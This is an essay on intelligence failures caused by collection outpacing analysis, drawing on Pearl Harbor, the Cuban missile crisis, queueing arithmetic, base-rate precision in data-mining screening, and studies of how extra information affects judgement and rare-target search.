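# Intelligence failures when collection outpaces analysis

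## How collected material becomes a warning

An intelligence failure occurs when an attack or other hostile act surprises a government because its intelligence agencies did not warn it. Inquiries often find afterwards that the agencies already held evidence of the plan. One explanation is that collection had outpaced analysis. Collection means gathering raw material such as intercepted messages, photographs, records and reports from human sources. Analysis means judging what the material signifies and what is likely to happen. On this explanation, the agencies gathered more than their staff could read, judge and connect, so they overlooked the evidence that mattered.

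Some intelligence failures probably do happen because an agency collects more than it can analyze. But a large agency can give good warnings even when it holds far more material than its staff can read, so the amount of unread material does not by itself prove much about why a warning failed. It is more useful to find where the evidence stopped on its way to the person who could have acted on it, which requires knowing the route.

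### The route of one message

Official guides label the steps from collection to warning differently. ODNI's *What is Intelligence?*, a public guide from the office that coordinates the US intelligence agencies, lists direction, collection, processing, exploitation and dissemination. The U.S. Air Force's *AFDP 2-0 Intelligence* adds analysis and production, and ends with evaluation and feedback. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Intelligence, Counter-intelligence and Security Support to Joint Operations* includes analysis in "processing". The American division is more convenient here because it separates making a message readable from judging what it means, and the two steps fail in different ways.

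In a hypothetical case, an armed group plans to raid a naval fuel depot at five on Thursday morning. At nine on Monday evening, one member texts another, "The piano comes Thursday, not Saturday. Two men at the north gate will be enough."

The first step is collection. Software at an intercept station records the text because the sender's telephone is on a list that the agency's planners drew up months earlier. If he had bought a new telephone on Sunday, the station would not have recorded the text. The station forwards its recordings in batches, so the text reaches headquarters at six on Tuesday morning, nine hours after it was sent.

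Gaps in collection can be hard to notice, even for well-equipped agencies. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing medium-range nuclear missiles in Cuba. Roberta Wohlstetter, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, examined the weeks before the discovery in a 1965 essay, reprinted in the CIA training volume *National Intelligence Estimates* (1967). American U-2 spy planes photographed the San Cristóbal area on 5 September and found no missiles. They did not photograph the area again until 14 October, 39 days later, when they found missiles there. The delay arose because other parts of the island needed covering, planners scheduled flights by weather forecast, and new anti-aircraft missiles made flying dangerous. The gap came to light only when members of Congress pressed officials about it.

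Processing and exploitation means decrypting, translating and indexing raw material, and marking up video, so that a person can use it. Technicians decrypt the piano text by noon on Tuesday, but it is in a regional dialect, and the agency employs few linguists who read it. The text joins a backlog of collected material awaiting review, and a linguist opens it at nine on Wednesday morning. Even without a delay, she could lose it by indexing it under household goods, where nobody searching for "depot" would find it. Before Pearl Harbor, as Wohlstetter recounts in the CIA volume, American staff handled Japanese diplomatic messages in a similar sequence: interception, transmission to Washington, a decision on priority, decoding, translation and delivery. The longest delay between interception and translation in the congressional record was 54 days.

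Triage is the decision in that sequence about what staff review first and what they leave unread. It can happen at several points, before translation as well as after. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff describe it in a paper as a duty of the commander and senior staff, whose stated priorities ration the limited capacity to collect material and work through it. In the invented case, a watch officer applies such priorities on Wednesday morning. Her list concerns weapons smuggled through the airport, and a text about a piano from a junior member of the group ranks low on it. She could reasonably leave it unread, but she happens to pass it on because it changes a date, and it reaches an analyst at two in the afternoon.

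The analyst has followed the group for years and knows that its members do not own a piano, but he cannot tell from the text alone which gate is meant, or why. Police elsewhere have a report of a stolen fuel-company uniform and a photograph of the depot's fence from a seized phone. He may become suspicious if he can see those items, but without them he may decide that the sender is helping a relative move house.

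Joining pieces in this way is slow even when it succeeds. General Carroll, head of the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1962, received thousands of reports about Cuba. According to testimony that Wohlstetter quotes, he came to suspect a missile site from three or four pieces of evidence, sometime between 18 September and 14 October. He had tested the same idea at other locations and found it wrong. This time he submitted the location as a target for the next flight, and the photographs confirmed his suspicion. Wohlstetter comments that the interval was short for forming a hypothesis and long only compared with the speed of the Soviet construction crews.

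Dissemination is the delivery of the result to people who can use it. On the way, it passes through managers, other agencies and briefers, who each have a reason to adjust it. The CIA volume describes how a formal national estimate was produced in the 1960s. Agencies sent contributions to a drafting staff, a board reviewed the draft, the agencies' representatives discussed and revised it, and a committee of agency heads approved it before it went to the National Security Council. An urgent report goes through fewer steps but is subject to the same pressures. In another essay in the volume, Fred Greene complained that participants in such a process too often water down the content. In the invented case, the analyst writes that a raid on a guarded site is possible on Thursday. Two colleagues object that he has only one source, and the version sent at eight on Wednesday evening refers to "possible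 movement of goods, purpose unclear".

That version goes to the principal, the person or body who the work is for and who must judge it, such as a commander, a minister or a company's directors. According to ODNI, the law names the President, the National Security Council, heads of departments, senior military commanders and Congress as principals for the US agencies. In the invented case the principal is an interior minister, and she has nine hours left. The text took 47 hours to reach her. For 30 of those hours it was waiting for someone to start work on it, nine at the station and 21 in the linguist's queue. More linguists would have shortened the wait but would not have restored the sentence about a raid.

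The minister now has to choose between acting on a vague report and asking for a better one. Earlier in the day, the analyst faced a similar choice between alerting the minister immediately and waiting until more was known. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* builds its mathematical model around this decision. The choice depends on how likely the analyst thought an attack was before the new signals arrived, how far those signals change that estimate, how fast the crisis is moving, and what the analyst believes the minister would prefer.

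A simplified calculation shows why certainty is too high a standard. Suppose that closing the depot for a night costs $1 million and a successful raid costs $50 million. If closing it would reliably prevent the raid, the closure is worthwhile whenever the chance of a raid exceeds 1 in 50. More generally, a precaution that costs *C* and would prevent a loss *L* is worthwhile when the probability of that loss exceeds *C*/*L*. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* applies this reasoning to military planning, arguing for plans that leaders can carry out on ambiguous warning. But Thomas Schelling, in a foreword quoted by the blog SKMurphy, counted among the causes of surprise people's inability to rise to an occasion until they are sure it has arrived, which is usually too late.

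The calculation is incomplete, because a false alarm not only wastes a night but also makes officials less likely to act on later warnings. Folders like this one may arrive every week, and a minister who closes the depot every week will soon stop doing so. Cuban refugees had been reporting missiles for a year and a half before the real ones arrived. Officials grew tired of the earlier reports, which had turned out to concern anti-aircraft missiles or nothing at all. Greene observed that officials also discount an adviser who always stresses the worst possibility, because in their experience milder outcomes are more common.

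### Signals, noise and hindsight

Most later discussion uses two terms from Wohlstetter's essay, signal and noise. A signal is a piece of evidence that points to an action or to an adversary's intention to take it. Noise is the background of irrelevant or inconsistent signs, including signs that point the wrong way. Noise can still be true and useful. An accurate report about arms at the airport is noise with respect to the depot raid, but it may be a signal of something else.

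Analysts therefore cannot confidently sort signals from noise until they know which event the signals point to. On Wednesday the piano text is one of many odd messages about deliveries, but by Thursday afternoon, with the depot burning, anybody can read it correctly, and "two men at the north gate" looks like an obvious warning. Wohlstetter compares the historian to a reader of detective stories who turns to the last page first and then finds the clues easy to pick out.

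The clues in Cuba were much less clear at the time. A refugee's report of a "missile" might describe an anti-aircraft missile about 30 feet long, the 14-foot nose cone of a larger weapon, that weapon's nearly 60-foot body, or a fuel tank. Witnesses had mostly seen these objects at night, in motion, through closed shutters.

Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of his 1975 paper, tested how being told an outcome affects people's judgment of how probable it had been. Students in Israel read short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group was told no outcome. Each of the other groups was told that a different outcome had occurred, so most were told a false one. In one sample, students who were told no outcome gave a British victory an average probability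 of 33.8%, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Across all 24 such comparisons, students rated an outcome as more probable when told it had occurred, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The reported outcome also affected which facts they considered important. Those told of a British victory gave more weight to the sentence about British officers learning caution after sharp reverses.

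People who raise their estimate of an outcome's likelihood after learning that it happened may simply be learning from it. Fischhoff's second experiment is therefore more informative for members of an inquiry. He told 80 students the outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their answers were still distorted by an average of 9.2 points. When he asked a third group to guess the answers of students who had not known the outcome, the average distortion was 8.7 points.

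Attempts to replicate these results have had mixed success. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 890 people in 2021 and found the effect. The atlas records attempts by Pinto in 2024 and Seda and colleagues in 2025 as failures. The size of the bias is therefore uncertain, and students reading a paragraph about Nepal are in a very different position from investigators with subpoena powers and a year to read. The logical point about signals does not depend on the experiments. Someone reading the file before the event cannot use the outcome to judge which material matters, so a fair inquiry has to include the material that later turned out not to matter.

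### Four kinds of miss

With the route in view, one can divide failures by the point at which the evidence stopped. The depot raid could succeed in any of these ways:

1. The evidence was never collected: the sender changes telephones on Sunday, and no station records his text.
2. The evidence was collected but not read in time: the station records the text, and the linguist opens it on Friday.
3. The evidence was read but misjudged: the analyst reads the text on Wednesday and concludes that somebody is moving a piano.
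4. The evidence was understood by someone but not joined to the rest or delivered: the analyst suspects a raid, and the police never send him the photograph of the fence.

Overload in the strict sense covers only unread material, meaning evidence that the agency had and that people with enough time would have read. The Cuban record contains a mild example of unread material. The Navy photographed crates holding Soviet bombers on 28 September 1962, but analysts did not evaluate the pictures until 9 October, eleven days later, and the result went out on 10 October. The dates do not show whether the pictures were waiting in a queue or were delayed for some other reason, so a claim of overload would need more evidence.

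Volume can contribute to misjudgement, since an analyst with 200 messages to read gives each one less thought, and a long run of false alarms dulls attention. But analysts also misjudge evidence when they have plenty of time. In 1962 they noticed that large-hatched Soviet freighters bound for Cuba were riding high in the water, as ships do when carrying bulky, light cargo such as missiles. The ships had been built to carry lumber, and shipping specialists apparently inferred that the Soviets were short of vessels and had sent the ones they could spare. The observation fitted what most of them already believed, that Moscow would not put strategic missiles in Cuba. It is not clear that reading fewer reports would have changed the inference.

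A large volume of material can also make it harder to combine evidence held in different places. More material usually means more desks handling it and more summaries that omit details. But even two offices with only one document each will fail to combine their evidence if neither is allowed to show its document to the other.

When an agency fails because it never collected the evidence, it needs more material, or material from somewhere else. Collecting less, the remedy for overload, would make the next failure more likely.

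The categories show where evidence stopped, but not always why. The long gap over San Cristóbal was a gap in collection, but it arose partly from the planners' assumption that Soviet crews could build no faster than American ones. Similarly, a message may sit unread because a watch officer with the wrong expectations put it at the bottom of the queue. An inquiry might then wrongly blame the length of the backlog instead of the order in which people worked through it.

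### When volume is to blame

The general question is when collecting more information leaves decision-makers less informed, and when people blame volume for a failure that had another cause. It arises wherever someone must judge work from records too large to read, which now includes companies whose directors oversee AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction).

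Four explanations for why collected material fails to produce a warning recur in the literature on surprise attack. The first is too much noise. Wohlstetter (1962) argued in *Pearl Harbor* that the United States had signals of the Japanese attack, but a mass of other material hid them. The second is too little precise information. The agencies had plenty of general material but nothing that showed when, where or how an attack would come. The third is wrong expectations, which lead people to fit the evidence to what they already believe. Northridge, in the CIA article *Pearl Harbor: Estimating Then and Now*, stressed national stereotypes and wishful thinking. The fourth is poor organization. Different offices held different pieces, and each could assume that another was putting them together.

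These answers can all be true of one event, but they justify different spending. An agency short of precise information should collect more of it, while one with a backlog should hire more people to read what it has or narrow its collection. These measures do little for an agency whose analysts have settled on the wrong idea of their opponent.

Some surprises may involve no correctable fault. Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the 1962 estimate that Soviet missiles in Cuba were unlikely, conceded in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* that the estimate had reached the wrong conclusion. But he held that no imaginable intelligence system could be sure of predicting a foreign government's actions in such a situation. Kent was defending his own office, which is a reason to read him with caution, but an inquiry that never allows for his explanation will always blame someone, even when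 there was no fault to correct.

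## The arithmetic of backlogs and rare targets

In the depot case, the text spent 21 hours in a linguist's queue. How long an item waits depends on how fast items arrive and how fast people can clear them. Collecting more can help or harm, depending on how many of the new items are worth reading and whether reviewers can find them without opening the rest.

### How a backlog grows

Suppose *a* texts per day arrive at an office where *c* reviewers each clear *m* texts per day. The office can clear *cm* texts per day, so when *a* exceeds *cm*, the backlog grows by *a* − *cm* per day. Four linguists who each clear 25 texts per day can handle 100. If 120 arrive, the backlog grows by 20 per day and reaches 1,000 after 50 working days. If texts are handled in order of arrival, one that arrives then waits ten working days. Adding a fifth linguist at that point would raise capacity to 125, but the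 backlog would shrink by only five texts per day and take 200 working days to clear.

An office with enough staff on average can still be slow. Little's law, a theorem about queues, states that the average number of items in a system equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time each spends there, or *L* = *λW* (Wolff, 2011, *Little's Law and Related Results*). If 50 texts arrive a day and the office holds 200 on average, the average text spends four days there. John Little published a proof in 1961, and *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) emphasizes the law's practical uses. For example, a manager can work out the average wait from two counts, without timing any texts.

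The law assumes a queue that is stable over the long run, so it does not apply to a backlog that grows without end. It holds for any reading order. If people choose the order without considering how long each text takes to read, the average wait stays the same, so triage shortens the wait for urgent texts by lengthening it for the others.

Little's law also helps to show why waits lengthen sharply before an office reaches capacity. Take a single linguist who can clear *M* texts a day. Texts arrive at random moments, and reading times vary so much that the time she has already spent on a text is no guide to how much longer it will take. A new text finds, on average, *L* texts ahead of it, including the one she is reading. It has to wait for those and then for its own review, and each takes an average of 1/*M* of a day. Its total time in the office is therefore *W* = (*L* + 1)/*M*. Replacing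 *L* with *aW*, by Little's law, gives

*W* = 1/(*M* − *a*).

If a linguist can clear 100 texts in an eight-hour day and 50 arrive, she finishes the average text about ten minutes after it arrives. With 90 arrivals, the average rises to 48 minutes, and with 99 it rises to a full working day. The wait grows because texts arrive unevenly, and she cannot use idle minutes from earlier in the day when several arrive at once. More regular arrivals would shorten the wait, as would having several linguists share one queue, but it would still climb steeply as arrivals approached capacity.

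If a crisis raises arrivals from 90 texts a day to 150 for five days, the linguist ends the week with a backlog of about 250. When arrivals return to 90, she can clear only ten texts a day from the backlog, so she needs 25 working days to catch up. If she works through them in order, a text that arrives at the end of the crisis week waits about two and a half working days, compared with an average of 48 minutes before the crisis.

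### Why most flags are false

The size of a backlog does not show how much an agency loses by leaving it unread. A backlog of a million items might contain no evidence of an attack. Agencies that cannot read everything often use software to flag the items most likely to matter, and reviewers read only those.

The hit rate is the share of true targets that the software flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Typically the software gives every item a score and flags those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more targets but also flags more harmless items. *Information Awareness* (Jensen, Rattigan and Blau, 2003), a technical assessment of proposals to search records for terrorists, shows this trade-off with an ROC curve, a standard graph of the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. An agency can choose any point on its curve,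 but it needs better software or data to get a higher hit rate at the same false-alarm rate.

A reviewer cares about a different number, precision, which is the share of flagged items that are true targets. It depends on the two rates and on the base rate, the share of all items that were true targets before any screening. Call the hit rate *h*, the false-alarm rate *f* and the base rate *b*. Out of *N* items, *bN* are targets, and the software flags *hbN* of them. The other (1 − *b*)*N* are harmless, and it flags *f*(1 − *b*)*N* of those. Dividing the true flags by all the flags gives Bayes' rule for this case:

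precision = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Suppose an agency collects 1,000,000 items a day, of which 10 are true targets, and its software has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The software flags 9 of the targets and about 10,000 harmless items, a precision of about 1 in 1,100. That is much better than the 1 in 100,000 chance that a random item is a target, but a reviewer would still have to open about 1,100 flagged items for each target found.

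*Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (Jonas and Harper, 2006) illustrates the same effect with a medical test. The test detects 99% of cases of a disease and wrongly reports it in 1% of healthy people. If one person in a thousand has the disease, testing 300 million people correctly identifies 297,000 sick people and sends nearly three million healthy people for a biopsy. Jonas and Harper argue that searching the population's records for terrorists would be worse, because investigators would take time from genuine leads to pursue false ones.

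Kim Taipale, who directed a technology policy centre, replied to them a month later in Senate testimony, *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs* (2007). He accepts the arithmetic. In his example, a screening system that is 99.9% accurate, looking for 3,000 terrorists among 300 million people, flags 2,997 of them and about 300,000 other people. But he disputes the conclusion drawn from it, because low precision can be acceptable when a flag takes little work to check. He cites a 1971 case in which an American court accepted a behavioural profile for hijackers, although only 6% of the people searched because of it were armed. Searching a passenger takes minutes, but investigating a suspected terrorist can occupy several people for weeks, and the same precision might then be far too low.

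### What a second stream does

Suppose the agency has 14 reviewers who each check 100 flags a day, or 1,400 in total. About 10,009 flags arrive each day, so the backlog grows by about 8,600 a day. If the reviewers open flags in random order and recognize every true target they open (real reviewers miss some), they find 1,400 × 9/10,009, or about 1.26 targets a day.

The agency then starts collecting a second million items a day, which contain no targets. The software flags another 10,000 harmless items a day, so the reviewers, who still check 1,400 flagged items a day, find about 0.63 targets. If the second million contained 5 targets instead, the software would flag an average of 13.5 targets a day, up from 9, but the reviewers would find only about 0.94, fewer than they found before the agency added the second million.

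The general rule is that, with fixed capacity,

targets found = reviews × precision.

When two streams are mixed, their combined precision is the average of their separate precisions, weighted by the number of flags in each. A new stream therefore raises the number of targets found only if its flags are more precise than the existing ones. In the example, the second million would have to contain more than 10 targets. With 20, the reviewers would find about 1.9 a day.

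The rule applies only to an agency that already has more flags than it can check. An agency with spare reviewers could check the new flags too and lose nothing. The rule also counts every target equally, even though a less precise stream might be the only source on the most dangerous group. And it treats each item separately, although a second stream can help people understand the first. In the depot case, the police photograph of the fence was valuable mainly for what it added to the text about the piano.

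Collection can also grow by adding facts about each person. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025), a mathematical preprint, models a system that checks everybody against 1,000 indicators, such as having visited a particular place. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each one. The chance of matching 15 indicators named in advance is about 1 in 30 decillion. But if the system flags anyone who matches any 15 of the 1,000, it flags about 226 innocent people in a city of a million. The number of chance matches per person roughly follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 5, so in a large population a few people will have 15 or more.

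If the number of indicators doubles to 2,000 and the threshold stays at 15, the average number of chance matches rises to 10. By the same formula, the system would flag about 83,000 innocent people. Here the extra data raises the false-alarm rate itself, by far more than a factor of two.

Pollanen concludes that beyond some scale no adjustment of the threshold can prevent failure. This conclusion depends on a strict definition, which counts a system as failed once it is almost certain to flag at least one innocent person. The agency with 1,400 reviews a day could check all 226 people and have most of the day left. It could also raise the threshold from 15 to 24 when the indicators double, which would reduce the false alarms to about 120. The number of true targets missed as a result would depend on how many indicators they match, but the model doesn't include true targets.

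### The case for setting the new stream aside

An obvious objection to the claim that more data can reduce the number of targets found is that nobody has to read the second million. If the reviewers ignore it, they still find 1.26 targets a day, and they have an archive to search if a name comes up later. Apart from the cost of collecting it, an additional stream could never hurt reviewers who were free to ignore it.

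The objection becomes stronger if the reviewers read flags in order of score. Reading 1,400 flags in random order is inefficient because it treats an item barely above the threshold like one far above it. Suppose that the scores of harmless items follow a bell curve, and that the scores of true targets follow another of the same width with a higher centre. A gap of 3.6 standard deviations between the centres reproduces the 90% hit rate and the 1% false-alarm rate. The table gives the average number of targets found when the reviewers open 1,400 flags at random and when they open the 1,400 with the highest scores.

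| Items a day | True targets | Found in random order | Found in score order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 1.26 | 7.3 |
| 2,000,000 | 10 | 0.63 | 6.6 |
| 2,000,000 | 15 | 0.94 | 9.9 |

Ranking matters much more than the size of the collection in this example. It also makes the stream with 5 targets helpful, although that stream did harm when items were reviewed in random order. With ranked flags, a new stream helps if its highest-scoring items are more likely to be targets than the last items the reviewers would otherwise have opened, so its average precision no longer determines whether it helps. A stream with no targets still does slight harm, because a few of its harmless items get high scores, but reviewers who knew that it had no targets could avoid this harm.

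Jensen and colleagues made a similar objection to the early critics of data mining, who had assumed that software would classify each person separately, only once, as a yes or no. Their simulation grouped people into clusters of five, representing families or terrorist cells, and linked each person to four others, about half of them in the same cluster. The software first scored each person alone, then averaged that score with the scores of the people linked to them. Innocent people with unusually high scores usually had low-scoring neighbours, so averaging made the scores more reliable and gave a higher hit rate at every false-alarm rate.

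The simulated task was easier in one respect than a real search for terrorists. Two in every hundred clusters were targets, whereas Jensen and colleagues noted that even extremely high estimates put potential terrorists at fewer than 1 in 10,000 people in the United States. A better ROC curve still helps when targets are rarer, but precision may remain very low. The researchers described their model as illustrative and did not claim that it showed a real system would work.

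Taipale relied on this work and on later research into screening in stages, where each stage passes only its positive results to a slower and more accurate one. In the worked example, suppose a second check also has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first. It reduces 10,009 flags to about 108, of which 8 are true, and the reviewers could read them all in a morning. But if the same features mislead both checks, the second passes nearly all 10,009 flags. Jensen and colleagues acknowledged this difficulty. Members of a cluster resemble each other in many ways, so software that wrongly suspects one of them may well suspect them all.

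### When setting aside fails

Reviewers can find ten times as many targets only if the scores are good. A ranking unrelated to the truth is no better than random order, and one based on a wrong idea of the enemy can be worse. The watch officer in the depot case ranked messages by their connection with weapons at the airport, which pushed the text about the depot towards the bottom.

Jonas and Harper doubted that anybody could build a good ranking for terrorism. Banks learn to detect card fraud from thousands of known examples a year, whereas terrorist attacks are few and differ from one another. Looking for unusual behaviour would not help much, since terrorists could try to behave normally. Taipale answered that software could learn to recognize the more common activities that come before an attack, such as identity theft, money transfers and weapons purchases. This argument is reasonable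 for large plots with many preparations but weaker for one person acting alone. Jensen and colleagues conceded that their own method would offer almost no advantage against people with no links to other terrorists.

Jonas and Harper also describe a list that the owner of a data company drew up in the days after September 11. He searched records on people in the United States and picked out the 1,200 he considered the biggest threats. Five of them were hijackers. One true target in 240 names would be very good by the standards of the worked example, and a team could investigate everyone on the list. But he already knew who had carried out the attack and how, so the list does not show what the same search would have produced in August.

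The two sides may be closer than their language suggests. Taipale quotes a blog post in which Jonas wrote, nine months before the paper, that data mining could be quite useful for deciding which of an overwhelming number of existing suspects to pursue first. Such triage starts from a group with a higher base rate than the general population. The dispute is mainly about whether software can find people whom nobody suspected. A 2008 US National Research Council report sided with the critics, concluding that the automated identification of terrorists was neither feasible nor desirable as a goal, according to a news account relayed by the blog The Noisy Channel (2008). The blogger thought the important question was whether such methods worked better than the alternatives.

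To set a stream aside, reviewers also need to know which items came from it and how good it is. If an agency merges its sources into one database without labels, reviewers cannot skip the worse source. Even with labels, they may need a long time to discover which source is worse. If they spend a day opening flags in random order from the original stream in the example, they will find no targets about 28% of the time, compared with about 53% for a stream with half as many targets. One bad day is therefore weak evidence about either stream, and reviewers who abandon a stream after a bad week will sometimes abandon the better one.

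*Information Selection in Intelligence Processing* (Nevo, 2011), a thesis by a captain in the Israeli army, treats deciding which conversations to review as a choice between exploring new sources and exploiting known ones. Reviewers who listen only to the conversations that have been useful so far never learn about the others, but sampling widely means spending much of their time on gossip. The thesis compared rules for choosing the next conversation in simulations on a network based on the group behind the bombing of the US embassy in Tanzania, with invented bystanders added. One rule always chose the most promising conversation, and others mixed in some exploration. The rules' results differed more when relevant conversations were more common, which suggests that the choice of rule may matter least when targets are very rare.

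*Finding the needles in the haystack* (Dimitrov, Kress and Nevo, 2016) developed the approach into a model of a network that includes both adversaries and harmless people. When a reviewer screens a message, the model updates what is known about the people at both ends and the link between them, which changes the order in which other messages are worth reading. Reviewers can therefore improve their ranking as they work, which a fixed score does not allow. Nevo left several complications for later work, including reviewers' errors and messages that lose their value with time, both of which would matter for a text about a raid on Thursday.

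Even reviewers who know that a stream is poor may be afraid to ignore it. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organization, points out that an agency that monitors everybody will probably hold some information on anyone who later commits an attack, and that people will ask why it did not act. In the worked example, if reviewers open flags at random, adding the stream with 5 targets raises the number of true targets that the software flags but nobody reads from about 7.7 a day to 12.6. An inquiry into any of them would find that the warning was in the files. A manager who tells staff to skip a stream takes responsibility for everything in it, but is unlikely to get credit for the targets they find with the time saved. It is safer for the manager's career to have staff look briefly at everything, which is close to reading in random order.

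*Intelligence Failures* (Garicano and Posner, 2005) applied organizational economics to the issues raised by two American commissions, one on the September 11 attacks and the other on the mistaken belief that Saddam Hussein had kept weapons of mass destruction. A later survey, *Why organizations fail* (Garicano and Rayo, 2015), divides the causes of failure into incentive problems, where people do not want to do what the organization needs, and bounded rationality, where they lack the information to do it. Reviewers with an unlabelled database lack information, so labels and a record of past results would help them. These measures would be much less help to a manager who already knows which stream is worse and expects to be blamed for whatever it contained.

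## What more material does to human judgement

The worked example assumed that reviewers recognize every true target they open. Real reviewers make mistakes, and the amount of material they have can affect how often they are wrong and how confident they are. Most of the evidence comes from studies of racing experts, clinicians, radiologists and baggage screeners, not intelligence analysts.

### More confidence, little more accuracy

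In a talk to investment researchers, *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, Slovic (1973) described a study of eight expert handicappers, who predict the results of horse races. His team showed them a list of 88 items from a typical racing chart, such as the weight a horse would carry and the number of days since its last race. Each handicapper chose the 5, 10, 20 and 40 items he would most want to know. He then predicted the first five finishers in 40 past races, with the horses' names removed. He predicted each race four times, first with his 5 chosen items about each horse, then with 10, 20 and 40, and stated his confidence each time.

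Collins reports in *Additional information* that the handicappers picked the winner 17% of the time whether they had five, ten or 40 items, compared with 10% for guessing among ten horses. Their average confidence rose from 19% with five items to 24% with ten and more than 30% with 40.

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, presented the study to intelligence analysts in his book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Center for the Study of Intelligence, 1999). In the chapter *Do You Really Need More Information?*, he suggested moving some money from expensive collection programmes to research on how analysts think.

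Eight handicappers are a small basis for that advice. Together they made 320 predictions at each level of information, so chance alone could shift the 17% by about two percentage points, and the study could have missed a small improvement. The average also hides individual differences: three handicappers became less accurate with more information, two improved and three stayed about the same. Most importantly, they chose their best five items first, so everything they received later was less useful in their own opinion. Analysts cannot choose the order in which evidence arrives, so the most useful item may come last.

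The extra items also made the handicappers less consistent. In a talk excerpted in *Study of Horse Handicappers* (Big Al, 2020), Slovic reports that their two rankings of the same race differed more when they had more information.

In 1965 Stuart Oskamp gave 32 psychologists a case file in four instalments and asked them 25 questions about the subject's personality after each one. Heuer recounts that their confidence rose strongly while their accuracy barely improved. *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reported three studies in which confidence rose more than accuracy. The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011) describes one of them. Experts in college football predicted the winners of games between unnamed teams, first from six statistics about each team and eventually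 from 30. Their accuracy rose from 63% to 67%, while their confidence rose from 68% to 79%. The extra statistics may have helped a little, but much less than the experts thought.

Tsai and colleagues suggest that people fail to allow for their limited ability to use additional information. Heuer describes supporting research in which stock market analysts predicted the long-term price growth of 50 securities and then explained how much weight they had given to each factor. A statistical model fitted to their predictions described their judgements better than their own explanations did. Experts in such studies usually rely on a few factors but believe they are using many. Someone who has read 40 items may therefore feel all 40 support the conclusion, even if only four affected it.

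Heuer thought information could still be useful, but that most of what analysts read adds detail to things they already know or concerns factors that make little difference. Such material raises confidence without improving accuracy. Accuracy improves when analysts learn the true value of a key fact or better understand how the facts fit together. In the depot case, the photograph of the fence could have improved accuracy, but another hundred texts about deliveries probably could not. Heuer also noted that contradictory information can lower an analyst's confidence.

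Other studies, however, link more information to greater accuracy. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, studied people predicting world events, which is much closer to intelligence work than handicapping is. As news arrived, the forecasters became more accurate, and their confidence rose at about the same rate. But the organizers scored their predictions, whereas analysts, according to Heuer, get little systematic feedback. In *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration*, the people who gathered more information also made better estimates, although they may have been more careful thinkers in other ways.

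There is therefore good evidence that extra material raises people's confidence when it mostly repeats or elaborates on what they already have, but reading more does not always have this effect.

### Lower accuracy and slower decisions

Evidence that more information makes people less accurate is weaker and more specific. According to Collins, people in a study by Hall and colleagues predicted professional basketball games less accurately when they knew the teams' names as well as their statistics. In a betting experiment reported in *The illusion of knowledge* (2007), fans who knew the names earned less money but still believed the names had helped them. However, a name adds very little information. The names may have made predictions worse by reminding fans of reputations that the statistics did not support, in which case the problem was the kind of information rather than the amount.

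*Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse* (Kelly, 2015) reports a related effect in 19 experiments with 10,895 participants. People who predicted details of a game, such as how many hits each baseball team would get, were worse at predicting who would win. The experiments ruled out inattention and fatigue as causes. This is strong evidence that concentrating on details can distort a broader judgement, but participants were asked to make extra predictions, not to read extra material.

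Writers on information overload often claim that decisions improve with more information up to a peak and then get worse. To demonstrate such a curve, researchers would need to test at least three amounts of information and see accuracy rise and then fall. The handicappers' average accuracy neither rose nor fell. The football experts finished slightly more accurate than they started, and the basketball fans did worse because of one kind of fact. A peak may well exist for some tasks, especially when people have little time. But these experiments give no reason to expect the same curve for all tasks, and a manager could not use them to decide how many reports an analyst should read in a day.

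An office's results can also decline without anyone's judgement getting worse, as happened in the worked example when the agency added a stream with no targets. A graph of those results would look like the falling half of the overload curve, but the remedy would be better ranking rather than shorter reports.

More material can also slow decisions down. The experiments on confidence offer little evidence about this, because they mainly measured accuracy and confidence. But a handicapper with five items on each of ten horses has 50 items to read, and with 40 on each horse he has 400. At the same reading speed, he would take eight times as long to make a prediction that was, on average, no better. People can skim, so the real delay is usually smaller, but even a short delay matters to a minister with nine hours left.

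Having a question in mind may save some of that time. In studies of medical diagnosis that Heuer cites, students who focused on collecting information thoroughly, rather than on forming and testing hypotheses, were less accurate than average.

### Why searchers miss rare targets

Collecting more harmless material also makes true targets rarer among the items that reviewers see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools in images made of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. They also decided more quickly that no tool was there when tools were rare. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect, where "prevalence" means the base rate.

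Most researchers think the searchers can still tell a target from a harmless object but want more evidence before reporting a target. A meta-analysis of 29 publications, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), notes that an earlier meta-analysis by Horowitz supported this explanation.

Two bell curves, like those for the scores of flagged items, show how it works. Let *d* be the gap between their centres in standard deviations, and measure scores from the centre of the harmless curve. If the base rate is *b*, a searcher who wants to make as few errors as possible should report a target when the score exceeds

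*d*/2 + ln((1 − *b*)/*b*)/*d*.

With *d* = 3 and a base rate of 50%, this threshold is 1.5, and the searcher misses about 7% of targets, as in the experiment. With a base rate of 1%, the threshold rises to about 3.0 and she misses about half. The real searchers missed 30%, so on this model they raised their threshold by less than the rule requires.

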